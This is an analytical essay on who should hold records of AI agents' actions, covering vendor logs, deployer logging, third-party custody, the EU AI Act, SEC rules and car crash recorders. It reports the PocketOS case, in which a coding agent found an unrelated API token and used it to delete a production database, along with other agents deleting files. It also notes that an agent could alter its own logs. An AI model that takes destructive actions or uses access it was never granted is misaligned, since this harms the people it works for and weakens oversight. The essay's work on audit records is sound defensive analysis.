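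A third dispute was about publication. Victims of the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, their families and the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, and OpenAI asked the court to keep the attacker's ChatGPT conversations sealed. The judge refused (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The ruling, dated 3 December, allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons (Faisal, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026). The plaintiffs had asked for those redactions. A court can therefore release logs that a vendor wants kept secret, but only if the logs still exist and someone has sued.

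### Contract terms for the pump order

A business deployer is better placed than these families because it can negotiate before anything goes wrong. Suppose the agent placed the pump order on 1 March, the 4,000 pumps arrived on 20 March, and the wholesaler's lawyer first wrote to the vendor on 8 April. If the vendor keeps API logs for 30 days, it deleted the log of the order on 31 March.

A right to export would have let the wholesaler download the vendor's record on 2 March. The contract should require exports to be in a format that software can read and to contain full entries, including the model's inputs, its tool requests, the exact model version and the times. It should also require separate labels for content the vendor never captured and content it withholds. Vendors are unlikely to agree to export reasoning traces routinely, so a realistic compromise is for the vendor to keep a readable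 copy of them and show it to an agreed expert in a dispute.

The exported record would be most credible if it went against the vendor's interest. Few people would doubt a record showing that the model received 400 and requested 4,000. A record showing that the model correctly requested 400 would favor the vendor, so the wholesaler should compare it with its own log of the same request.

A vendor can't practically give notice before deleting every log entry, so the contract should set a minimum retention period and require notice before the vendor shortens it, closes the service or deletes anything early. A period of 180 days would easily have covered the lawyer's letter. The Copilot case is a reason to also require the vendor to tell the customer promptly if it discovers that its logs were incomplete, including which dates and types of action were affected.

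The wholesaler also needs a right to have the vendor preserve records on request. With that right, it could have sent the vendor the session's identifier on 20 March and stopped the deletion, which was then 11 days away. OpenAI's stated reasons for keeping abuse-monitoring logs beyond 30 days are legal requirements and protecting its services or third parties from harm, and they don't include a customer's request. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows different retention periods by agreement. The hold should also cover the vendor's internal logs and the reasoning trace, and the vendor should confirm in writing what it has kept and what is already gone. Since the supplier has no contract with the vendor, its supply agreement could require the wholesaler to request a hold whenever the supplier asks for one.

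The customer's access to the record has to continue after the contract ends, because a wholesaler that blames the model for 180,000 euros of unwanted pumps may well change vendors. Access should last until the deadline for legal claims about the agent's work has passed, and it shouldn't depend on keeping a premium licence.

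## Leaving the record with the deployer or the user

A wholesaler that keeps its own log of the pump order can still read that log on 8 April, even if the vendor has deleted its records by then. But the wholesaler has to set up logging before anything goes wrong, and what it can prove later depends on where in the system it recorded activity.

### Where a deployer can capture the record

A deployer can log events in the software that runs the agent, at a gateway in front of the agent's tools, or in the systems the agent acts on.

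The software that runs the agent can record the most about the task, from the user's instruction to failed attempts. It can record much less of what happens inside another program it launches. If the model asks it to run a clean-up script, the log may contain only that one command, even if the script deletes a thousand files. This software also often runs on the same machine and with the same permissions as the agent's commands, so the agent could alter the log.

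A gateway is a separate server that passes on the agent's tool calls and logs the caller, the arguments and the response. The agent has no ordinary way to edit a log on another machine, and the gateway can hold a call until somebody approves it. But it doesn't receive the user's instruction unless the agent's software sends it along, and it misses any call that takes another route. It also doesn't record changes made after a call passes through it. If the wholesaler's software converts single pumps into boxes of ten after the gateway, the gateway will log 400 while the supplier receives an order for 4,000. The wholesaler should therefore log the order at the last point before it leaves.

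The systems an agent acts on, such as a database or a mail server, record the effect of an action however the agent carried it out, but they are worse at identifying who caused it. If the agent uses an employee's login, the database attributes the action to the employee. Giving each agent its own credentials mostly fixes this, as long as the agent can't find anyone else's.

When an agent works on a computer's files, the operating system's own logs are a poor substitute for a dedicated record of its actions. In *Right to History*, a proposal for records that users keep themselves, Zhang (2026) explains that Linux's audit framework logs low-level operations, such as opening a file or starting a program, without connecting them to the agent's task. The log is also plain text, so anyone with full administrator rights can silently edit it. Tools based on eBPF, a Linux feature for running small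 monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system, are more flexible but also don't connect operations to the task. Zhang suggests using their traces to check what an agent claims to have done, but this would first require working out which low-level operations belong to which action, which is still an open research problem.

### What survived the PocketOS deletion

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database in April 2026 did so in a way that a gateway could easily have missed. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an API token (a password for software), found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains,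 and Crane says the company did not know the token could also delete production data.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and confirms that Railway's API accepted it as an authenticated request. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the older API endpoint that the agent called did not. Railway also offers agents a server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. A log of calls to those tools would not have included the deletion, because the agent called the API directly. To log it, PocketOS would have had to force all the agent's network traffic through the gateway.

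The two companies gave different accounts of the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the database, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest recoverable copy was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite, and the old endpoint had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The offsite copies did exist, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway confirmed the data was recovered. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact.

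Before that, Crane had waited more than 30 hours without a clear answer. Railway told TechRepublic that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket. Meanwhile, PocketOS had gone back to its three-month-old backup, not knowing that its cloud provider had something newer.

The public evidence about the agent's actions is thinner than the publicity suggests:

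| Holder | What it had or published | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | The authenticated deletion request and the token's level of access | Whether a person, a script or an agent sent it |
| PocketOS | The command and the agent's later explanation | What the agent read and did before the command |
| Cursor and Anthropic | No public statement by the time of the recovery | Whether they had logs of the session |
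| Payment, calendar and email services | Traces of PocketOS's customers' bookings | Everything about the agent |

Railway is the best source for the deletion itself. It had a reason to blame the customer, but it admits in its post that its own process for creating tokens didn't make the right level of access obvious, which makes the rest of its account more believable. Railway can't establish from its systems that an agent was responsible, because the API treated the request like any command from a person or an automated script. That claim comes from PocketOS.

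How the agent got the token is also in dispute. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics on social media said much the same, Crane answered, "Didn’t give it access, it found it". Both descriptions could be partly true, since somebody at PocketOS created the token and left it in a file. A log of the files the agent opened would help settle the dispute, and the software that ran the agent is the most likely source of that log. Crane's post contains no full session log, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

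If PocketOS had stored the agent's log on the deleted volume, the log would have been deleted too. An agent can destroy a log by accident, so METR's finding that no agent in its list of incidents effectively erased its logs offers little reassurance here. PocketOS's customers recovered some of their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails because those were outside the Railway account. The record of an agent's actions needs the same separation. It should be in an account whose credentials the agent can't find, and the agent's software should be allowed to add entries but not to change or delete them.

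### How far to trust the deployer

The deployer usually knows much more about the task than the vendor does, including any approvals, and it eventually learns the effects, such as how many pumps arrived at the warehouse. Businesses also already have to keep orders and invoices for tax and accounting, and financial firms face stricter rules, so deployers can add the agent's log to an existing archive more easily than they could start one from nothing.

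The main objection is that whoever holds the record has an interest in what it shows. The wholesaler could delete the log of a unit conversion or add an approval that nobody gave, and the supplier couldn't tell from the log alone. An organisation may also defend a record that is wrong, as the UK's Post Office did in the Horizon cases, where courts convicted branch managers using data from a faulty accounting system. In the pump case, the approval log needs outside protection most, because no other company has a copy to compare it with.

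Many deployers also lack the skills to keep the record. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of human oversight and log retention among the likely gaps at small companies. Teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, state when that person should intervene, and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is professional advice, not a survey, so it doesn't establish how common the gaps are. But PocketOS, a software company, misjudged what its own token could do, and a heating wholesaler is unlikely to do better without help.

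Some protections are easy to add. The wholesaler can put the log under an administrator outside the purchasing team and choose storage that delays deletion. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. That delay would save a log if somebody noticed the accident within 48 hours. It would not help in the pump case, because nobody had a reason to look at the log until the extra pumps arrived, 19 days after the order.

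### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, such as agents that screen job applicants. Ordering pumps isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these rules don't require the wholesaler to keep logs. Even where the rules apply, they don't specify who should hold the logs.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover keeping the resulting logs, in almost the same wording. activemind.legal's *Article 19*, a reproduction of the official text, requires providers to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". The European Commission's *Article 26* uses the same phrase for deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

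Under this wording, whoever already controls the logs must keep them, but the wording doesn't determine who that is. Suppose an employer buys an agent that screens applicants. If the agent runs entirely on the provider's servers and the employer gets no logs, only the provider has to keep them. If the employer runs the same product on its own servers, the duty moves to the employer. If each has part of the log, each must keep its part. The contract and the system's design settle who controls the logs before the Act applies. The two articles also leave unclear whether an employer "controls" logs that it could download but hasn't.

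A vendor that supplies only the model may have no duty under either article. If the employer builds its own screening agent on a hosted model, the employer is both provider and deployer of the high-risk system. The model vendor is neither, even though it may have the only full copy of the reasoning trace.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Older guides still give the original date for the first group, 2 August 2026.

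None of the regulation's 43 amending points changes the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26, but several nearby changes affect how they will work:

- The Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for some regulated products if product law already gives equivalent protection. That could reduce the provider's logging duties but not the deployer's, because Article 26 is outside the range.
- The Commission's guidelines on the Act must now cover Article 26, which gives it a chance to explain what "control" means.
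- Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including the model. The agreement has to specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can now lead to fines, so the agreement is a good place to settle access to the model vendor's logs.

These rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a provider launched a screening agent in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, an employer could therefore use it in 2028 without any logging duty.

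### Records kept by the user

Private users have no duty to keep logs, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, but they can still lose a great deal. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, too fast for anyone to follow on a screen.

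Zhang argues that people should have a right to a complete and verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own hardware. People can already demand the data that a company holds about them, and Zhang would extend that right to records of what software did on their behalf. This is plausible, but users can have a right to a record without keeping it themselves. A vendor could satisfy that right by providing good exports, much as a bank provides statements. The case for users keeping the record is strongest when the model also runs on their machine, because then there is no vendor log.

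Zhang built a program called PunkGo to test the idea. The agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the user has allowed this agent to act on that target and that the agent hasn't used up its budget, a limit on how much it can do. PunkGo then adds an entry to the log and returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash. Users can also require their approval for certain actions, in which case PunkGo logs the request and waits. If the user refuses, the agent still loses 20% of the budget the action would have used, so it can't flood the user with requests.

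The program is fast enough for one person. On a powerful desktop PC, the median time was between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, depending on the type of action, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. When Zhang bypassed the program and altered the third of five entries, the entry's hash no longer matched. Proving that an entry belonged to a log of 10,000 required 448 bytes.

But those speeds come from fresh logs. PunkGo reloads all the earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry, so it slows down as the log grows, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. At 1,000 actions a day, which is within Zhang's estimate of typical use, a log would reach that size in 100 days. Zhang proposes a fix but leaves it for future work.

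A more serious problem is that PunkGo records what the agent submits, which may not be what happened. The agent runs a command itself and then reports the result, and PunkGo checks only the form of the report. An agent like the one at PocketOS could send a deletion request to a cloud service and never report it to PunkGo. PunkGo also doesn't log attempts it rejects for exceeding the agent's permissions. In a test, it recorded all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones. Zhang calls this a deliberate trade-off and suggests logging rejections as an option. Logging them should be the default, because a blocked attempt may be the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Nian and colleagues also include such attempts among the events that a usable record needs.

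Most people probably couldn't run PunkGo, although Zhang didn't test it with users, so there is no direct evidence. A user would have to install the program, list what each agent may touch, set budgets, answer approval requests and back up the log somewhere the agent can't reach. Somebody who just wants their pages renumbered is unlikely to do any of this. The agent's maker would also have to adapt its software to submit actions. The idea would be more realistic if the recorder came with the operating system and was on by default, although the user would then have to trust the company that supplied it.

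Even a user who managed all this might not convince anyone else. The owner of a computer normally has administrator rights, and can use them to stop PunkGo, rewrite the stored entries and recompute the hashes so that they match. PunkGo has no defence against this. As one remedy, Zhang suggests publishing a hash of the whole log at regular intervals, through a public service or a trusted third party. A rewritten log would then no longer match the hashes already published.

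## Placing the record with a third party

A published hash lets outsiders check a log that its owner shows them, but it doesn't help if the owner loses the log or refuses to show it. An outside custodian can keep a copy for that situation. But people use "third-party custody" for four quite different arrangements, and a contract that only requires an "independent custodian" doesn't choose between them:

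- An outside company holds the full record.
- An outside company holds a sealed copy and releases it only on set conditions.
- An outside company holds only hashes, which fix the record's contents without revealing them.
- A public authority, or a body that acts for it, collects the record.

Third-party arrangements differ in who can read the record, who pays, and what happens if the custodian fails. Most practical experience with them comes from finance.

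### An outside company holds the full record

The deployer pays an archive company to store its log. The archive can read everything unless the deployer encrypts the log before sending it, and anyone else needs a right of access under a contract or the law. If the archive goes out of business, the deployer has only whatever copy it kept.

The US has detailed record-keeping rules for broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dates from 1948. Its current text, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires these firms to keep most business records for at least three or six years, depending on the type. These records include business messages and any approvals of them, so a broker-dealer whose AI agent emails customers would probably have to keep the emails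 and any approvals.

A broker may use an outside record-keeping service, but the service must file a written undertaking with the SEC stating that the records belong to the broker, that it will surrender them promptly on request, and that the SEC may examine them. The broker remains responsible for the records regardless of its contract with the service. The broker also needs a backup system or some other way to reach the records if the main system fails.

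According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a cloud company can file a lighter undertaking if the broker can reach its records without the company's help, even to transfer or decrypt them. The cloud company must also promise not to obstruct a trustee who is liquidating the broker. Contracts for agents' records should have a similar clause, because a deployer may go bankrupt during a dispute and the other side would then need to get the log from the deployer's liquidator.

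The EU has no equivalent rule for agents' logs, but it gives a legal advantage to anyone who uses a qualified electronic archive. "Qualified" means that a national supervisor has approved the provider for that particular service. Under Article 45i of the EU's eIDAS Regulation, added in 2024, courts presume that data in a qualified archive are intact and have the stated origin, for as long as the provider preserves them. An opponent who claims that the archived log was altered therefore has to produce evidence. A court can't reject data from an ordinary archive merely because the archive isn't qualified, but the presumption doesn't apply to those data.

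Like a matching hash, the presumption doesn't cover mistakes in the original entry.

The regulation also requires qualified providers to have enough money or insurance to cover claims against them, and to keep an up-to-date plan for closing the service. If a provider causes damage by breaching its duties, it has to prove that it wasn't negligent. Each EU country publishes a list of its qualified providers and the services they are qualified for. A deployer should check that its provider is listed for archiving, because a company may be qualified only for another service, such as electronic signatures.

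### An outside company holds a sealed copy

A sealed copy is encrypted so that the custodian can't read it, and a separate person, such as a notary, holds the key. The contract lists the events that allow the copy to be opened. Until one of them occurs, only the depositor can read the record, because it keeps the original. The parties can split the fee. Both the copy and the key need backups, since the parties would lose the copy if the custodian failed and be unable to open it if the key holder failed.

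The conditions for release have to be precise. If the contract allows release "in the event of a dispute," the parties can argue about whether a dispute exists. A better clause would require the third party to release the entries for a named order ten days after either party gives written notice, unless a court intervenes.

Rule 17a-4 has a similar arrangement, but the third party gets access to the broker's system instead of a copy of the records. The third party signs an undertaking to take reasonable steps to download a record for regulators if the broker fails to do so. It can't provide a record that is no longer in the system. To guard against such losses, the rule requires the system either to prevent overwriting and erasing or to log every change and deletion so that the original can be re-created.

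Until the SEC amended the rule in October 2022, every broker with electronic records had to engage such a third party. The law firm Davis Polk noted that many brokers saw an outsider with access to their systems as a security risk. Since 2023, brokers have been able to have a senior executive sign the undertaking instead. The executive can name up to two other officers as substitutes and up to three specialists to help.

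This reduces the risk of a leak, but everyone with access may then work for the broker. The SEC can accept that because it can examine and punish brokers. The supplier in the pump case has no such powers over the wholesaler, so it could rely much less on a promise from one of the wholesaler's executives.

### An outside company holds only hashes

Here the deployer sends the custodian a hash of each log entry, or of a whole day's log, and the custodian records when it arrived. The deployer pays for this, but not much, because a common type of hash is 32 bytes however long the log is. The custodian learns little more than that something happened at a certain time.

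In the pump case, the wholesaler had no reason to doctor its log until the extra pumps arrived on 20 March. If it had deposited a hash of the log on 1 March, it could show that the log it produced in April hadn't changed since then. But if the wholesaler loses or deletes the log, the hash can't recover its contents. The supplier could show only that the wholesaler once had a file matching the hash.

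If the custodian closes, deposited hashes remain useful as long as others have copies and can check the custodian's signatures without its help. The deployer should therefore keep every receipt and send a copy to the other party.

Some developers want to make the choice of custodian matter less. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of one such tool, argues that a record counts as evidence only if a stranger can check it without trusting the operator. The tool issues a signed, numbered receipt for each action, and anyone can verify the receipts with separate open software. If the record contains receipts 0 and 2, the software shows that 1 is missing. This catches a deleted receipt, but not an action for which no receipt was issued. As with PunkGo, an operator who controls the signing key could also rewrite the whole set without being detected,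 unless an outsider already had the originals.

Article 45k of the EU's eIDAS Regulation creates a presumption that entries in a qualified electronic ledger are intact and in the correct chronological order. If the wholesaler registers a hash of the manager's approval and then a hash of the order, the supplier would have difficulty arguing that the manager approved the order afterwards. The presumption covers only the ledger entries, so the wholesaler must still produce the two files and show that they match the hashes.

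### A public authority collects the record

Since 2014, private companies called trade repositories have collected records of derivatives trades in the EU. The EU's derivatives regulation, EMIR, normally requires both sides of a contract to report it to a repository by the next working day. The repositories charge fees, and the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, registers and oversees them. Financial authorities can read the reports they need for their work. The two sides can see and correct the data on their own contract, and the public can see only totals.

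Reporting by both sides makes a false or mistaken entry easier to find, because repositories have to compare the two reports even if the parties used different repositories. In the pump case, the wholesaler's report of 400 would have conflicted with the supplier's report of 4,000 within a day or two, long before the delivery. The check is weaker when one company reports for both sides, as a bank does by default when it trades over-the-counter derivatives with a small non-financial company.

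EMIR also requires a repository that loses its registration to transfer its data to other repositories and redirect new reports to them. Regulation doesn't guarantee good service, though. In 2016 ESMA fined a repository owned by the financial-services company DTCC 64,000 euros for failing to give regulators direct and immediate access to the data.

The US Consolidated Audit Trail is a larger and more troubled example. It tracks every order for listed shares and options from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled. Before it existed, regulators had to assemble this history from separate systems, which was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build it, and in 2016 it approved their plan. The exchanges reported that it was complete in July 2024 (SEC, *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*, 2026).

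The SEC and the bodies that run and police the markets can read the data. A company called FINRA CAT operates the system, but the exchanges' committee can choose another operator, so the record doesn't depend on that company's survival.

The cost has far exceeded the SEC's 2016 estimate of about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and after cuts the budget for 2026 is about $156 million. Much of the overrun came from growth in trading. The plan anticipated some 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reported that a round of cuts in March 2026 included shorter retention, so some of the savings came from keeping less of the record.

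Disputes over who pays have gone to court twice. In July 2025 a federal court invalidated the funding plan after the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group sued (Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025)). The SEC approved a revised plan in March 2026, and opponents challenged it within days.

Critics also say that groups owning several exchanges have too much influence over the system's budgets and design, because each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs it, according to the law firm Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*. The SEC's April 2026 list supports this concern, since 21 of the 27 bodies on it belonged to four groups, Nasdaq, Cboe, NYSE and MIAX.

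The dispute over personal data led to the most useful change. The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses and social security numbers in the same system as their trades. In 2020 the SEC waived the requirement to collect social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in 2025 it did the same for US investors' names, addresses and birth years. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the operators to delete the data they had already stored. Each customer still has a code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker for the name.

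An agent's log could be split the same way, with names in one place and actions in another. This would be harder because a trade report has fixed fields, while a prompt or an email can contain personal details anywhere in it.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Exchanges and brokers would report nearly the same data as now, to the SEC or a body it designates. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and supporters of public funding include Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the brokers' trade association SIFMA (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*). Their support is unsurprising, since the cost would move from the industry to taxpayers.

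Direct public control wouldn't remove the privacy risk. The American Securities Association, which has called the audit trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files in July 2026 as proof of the danger (Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls*). The leak is evidence that the SEC can lose sensitive files, but those files didn't come from the audit trail.

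Collecting agents' records this way would make most sense where an authority already supervises the activity, as with securities trading. Collecting the full logs of every purchasing agent would be expensive and would expose many companies' business dealings, mostly to settle private disputes over goods such as pumps.

### An optional outside log in the IETF draft

In May, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) published a first draft of *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Under their proposal, the user's software, the agent and each outside service would all record their own part of a task. They could then send these records to an auditing service, with an optional independent log to prove that the records existed.

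The independent log is append-only and issues a receipt for each record it registers. After that, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed in that form at that time. The log would usually contain only a hash of the record, while the deployer keeps the conversation itself. Even then, the log reveals that an interaction took place and when.

The draft is less clear about how independent the record-keeper has to be. It treats outside logging as optional, but also describes an auditing service separate from the agent as necessary for accountability. It then allows the software that hosts the agent to do the recording, and suggests registering the records with an outside log to reduce the risk of collusion. A vendor could therefore adopt much of the design without giving any outsider a readable copy, so a buyer should ask who operates each part.

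*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), as revised in September, adds another option: each agent's operator can run its own store and send its records to the store of the agent on the other side. If the supplier also used an agent, the supplier and the wholesaler would receive each other's records of the order on the day it was placed. Nobody would have to pay a custodian, and neither company could later change its account without contradicting the copy it had sent. The draft rightly warns that this requires more trust in the operators than an outside store would, since each still decides what to send.

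The draft has no solution for a service that refuses to record what happened, or for operators who all collude. It is also far from being a standard. Two people, at Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, wrote it, and the IETF has not formally endorsed it. It will expire on 11 March 2027 unless it is updated or replaced.

### How independent a paid custodian is

The deployer normally chooses the custodian, pays it and can replace it. A custodian that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to respond slowly when their opponents ask for records, or to interpret the release conditions narrowly, even if it never forges anything. The simplest remedy is for both sides to a contract to appoint the custodian together, split a fixed fee in advance and require both signatures to dismiss it. This suits regular trading partners like the wholesaler and the supplier, but it doesn't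 help a stranger whom the agent harms, because the stranger isn't a party to the contract.

Regulated status helps with that problem, because a supervisor can act even if the injured person has no contract. But qualified providers in the EU still pay for their own audits, which they need at least every two years. The fine on DTCC's repository also suggests that penalties may be too small to matter much to a large company.

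Ownership matters as well as fees. The cloud provision in Rule 17a-4 accepts an outside company that is the broker's affiliate, which is reasonable for storage but doesn't make the custodian independent. Google and Microsoft sell both models and cloud storage. If a deployer uses a Google model and archives its log in Google's cloud, the supposed third party is also the vendor. The contract should therefore exclude any custodian that shares an owner with one of the parties.

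An honest custodian can still hold a misleading record, because it stores only what it receives. Immediate, automatic deposits reduce the opportunity for selective editing, but they don't help if the software records only some events in the first place. The best check is again a second record from the other side of the transaction. The IETF draft provides for one by having outside services keep their own logs of the requests they receive.

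Concentration of data is the hardest problem because the usual remedies conflict. Giving copies to several custodians helps protect against any one of them losing, deleting or withholding the record, but every readable copy is another chance for a leak. An archive that serves hundreds of wholesalers would have their prices, suppliers and customers in one place, which would make it a much better target than any single wholesaler. Hash-only deposits avoid this, and a deployer can safely send the same hash to three custodians, but the deployer is then once again the only one with the contents.

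A sensible compromise is to deposit hashes of every entry and sealed copies of the few that only the deployer holds. For the wholesaler, those entries are mainly the approvals and the unit conversion log.

### The four arrangements and the pump order

| Arrangement | What the custodian has | Who can read it | Who pays | If the custodian fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | The wholesaler's log, including the approval and the order as sent | The wholesaler and the archive; the supplier if the contract allows | The wholesaler | The wholesaler's own log remains, without outside support |
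| Sealed copy | The same log, encrypted | Only the wholesaler at first; the supplier too after a dispute notice | Both companies | A second sealed copy is needed |
| Hashes only | A hash of the log and its time of arrival | The wholesaler has the only readable log | The wholesaler, very little | Saved receipts can still prove the log is unchanged |
| Public collection | No agent log, as no authority collects them for such orders | Nobody | Nobody | Does not apply |

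Some authorities would have a related document. Italy's tax authority, for example, runs the system that electronic invoices pass through, so it would have the supplier's invoice for 4,000 pumps. But nobody disputes the contents of that invoice.

With a sealed copy, the supplier could have opened the wholesaler's log about ten days after a notice on 20 March. If the log showed an order for 4,000 leaving the wholesaler's software, the supplier could stop arguing about its own booking system. The deposit should also include the wholesaler's copy of the model's request, so the two companies can trace the zero further back. The wholesaler would have had to arrange the deposit before 1 March, because a copy deposited after the pumps arrived would only preserve whatever the log contained by then.

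## How cars and aircraft settled who holds recorder data

Custody is simpler for cars and aircraft than for AI agents because car and aircraft recorders are physical devices that someone can take away. In the US, the data in a car's crash recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. After a serious air accident, public investigators take the aircraft's recorders. But some cars now also send their makers far richer data than the crash recorder stores, and a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash showed that the owner's right to the recorder's data is little help with the data sent to the maker.

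### What a car's crash recorder stores

A car's event data recorder stores a few seconds of data from around a crash. It continuously writes measurements such as speed, throttle and braking to a temporary buffer, replacing the oldest values. If a crash is severe enough, it copies the buffer to permanent memory, using backup power in case the car's battery has failed. It must also lock the data from any crash that set off an airbag, so that a later event can't overwrite it.

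A typical record from a car's event data recorder is 929 bytes, about the length of a short email, according to *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Part 563, the US regulation on these recorders, requires each one to store 15 items, none of which is a picture or a sound.

An investigator reads the recorder with a download tool that leaves the original data unchanged. The manufacturer must make this tool commercially available, so an owner's expert can read the data without the manufacturer's help. Agents' records need an equivalent tool.

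Part 563 doesn't require cars to have a recorder, though 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had one that complied. For years, it required compliant recorders to save only the last five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. In a study for NHTSA, Virginia Tech researchers found that five seconds was too short to capture the start of the driver's steering manoeuvre in 80% of rear-end crashes. Twenty seconds would have captured drivers' actions in 90% of the cases they analysed, and in December 2024 NHTSA adopted 20 seconds with ten readings a second.

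Manufacturers then asked for more time and got it. NHTSA's amendment, *Event Data Recorders* (2026), requires a quarter of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars to comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. The industry had warned that some companies might otherwise switch off their recorders, which the regulation would have allowed. NHTSA had estimated that the upgrade would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder. Because the recorder is voluntary, manufacturers could bargain over even a cheap improvement. A deployer that depends on a vendor's voluntary logging is in a similar position to NHTSA.

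### Who may read it

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else needs one of five exceptions:

- A court or an administrative authority authorises the retrieval.
- The owner or lessee consents.
- Federal safety investigators need the data for an authorised investigation or inspection.
- Emergency services need the data to decide on a medical response.
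- Researchers use the data for traffic safety and don't disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number.

An injured pedestrian doesn't own the car, so without the owner's consent they would usually have to go to court to get the data. The law also doesn't physically prevent access to the recorder. In comments on the 2026 amendment, a group at the engineering association IEEE warned that outsiders could copy or delete data through the car's diagnostic port, and proposed encrypted keys. NHTSA declined to adopt the group's standard because it was outside the amendment's scope.

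The EU has required a recorder in all new cars and vans since July 2024. UN Regulation 160 sets the technical requirements, including 23 items of data from before the crash. EU law bars the recorder from storing anything that identifies the individual car or its owner, and national authorities may get the data only for accident research and analysis. These rules protect drivers' privacy well, but they don't give an injured person a clear right to the data.

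### A separate recorder for who was in control

Neither system was designed to record whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, therefore requires a second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It logs the time at which the automated system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre, but it doesn't store speed or braking from moment to moment. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, which is meant to cover about six months of use.

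The US has no such requirement. NHTSA said in May 2026 that it was taking part in UN talks on a global rule for automated driving, and that rule might include a DSSAD. If the US votes for the rule, NHTSA must start the process of considering it for American cars, but doesn't have to adopt it.

A log of control has limits when a person and the software share control. In the Tesla crash, the car was steering itself while the driver pressed the accelerator, so an entry for "Autopilot on" would have been accurate but incomplete. The UN recorder wouldn't have been compulsory in that car, because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision.

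An agent's log of approvals is similar to a DSSAD, and it also needs to record each part of a decision separately. A buyer at the wholesaler might choose the pump and leave the quantity to the agent. An entry with only "approved by buyer" wouldn't show that the agent chose the quantity.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

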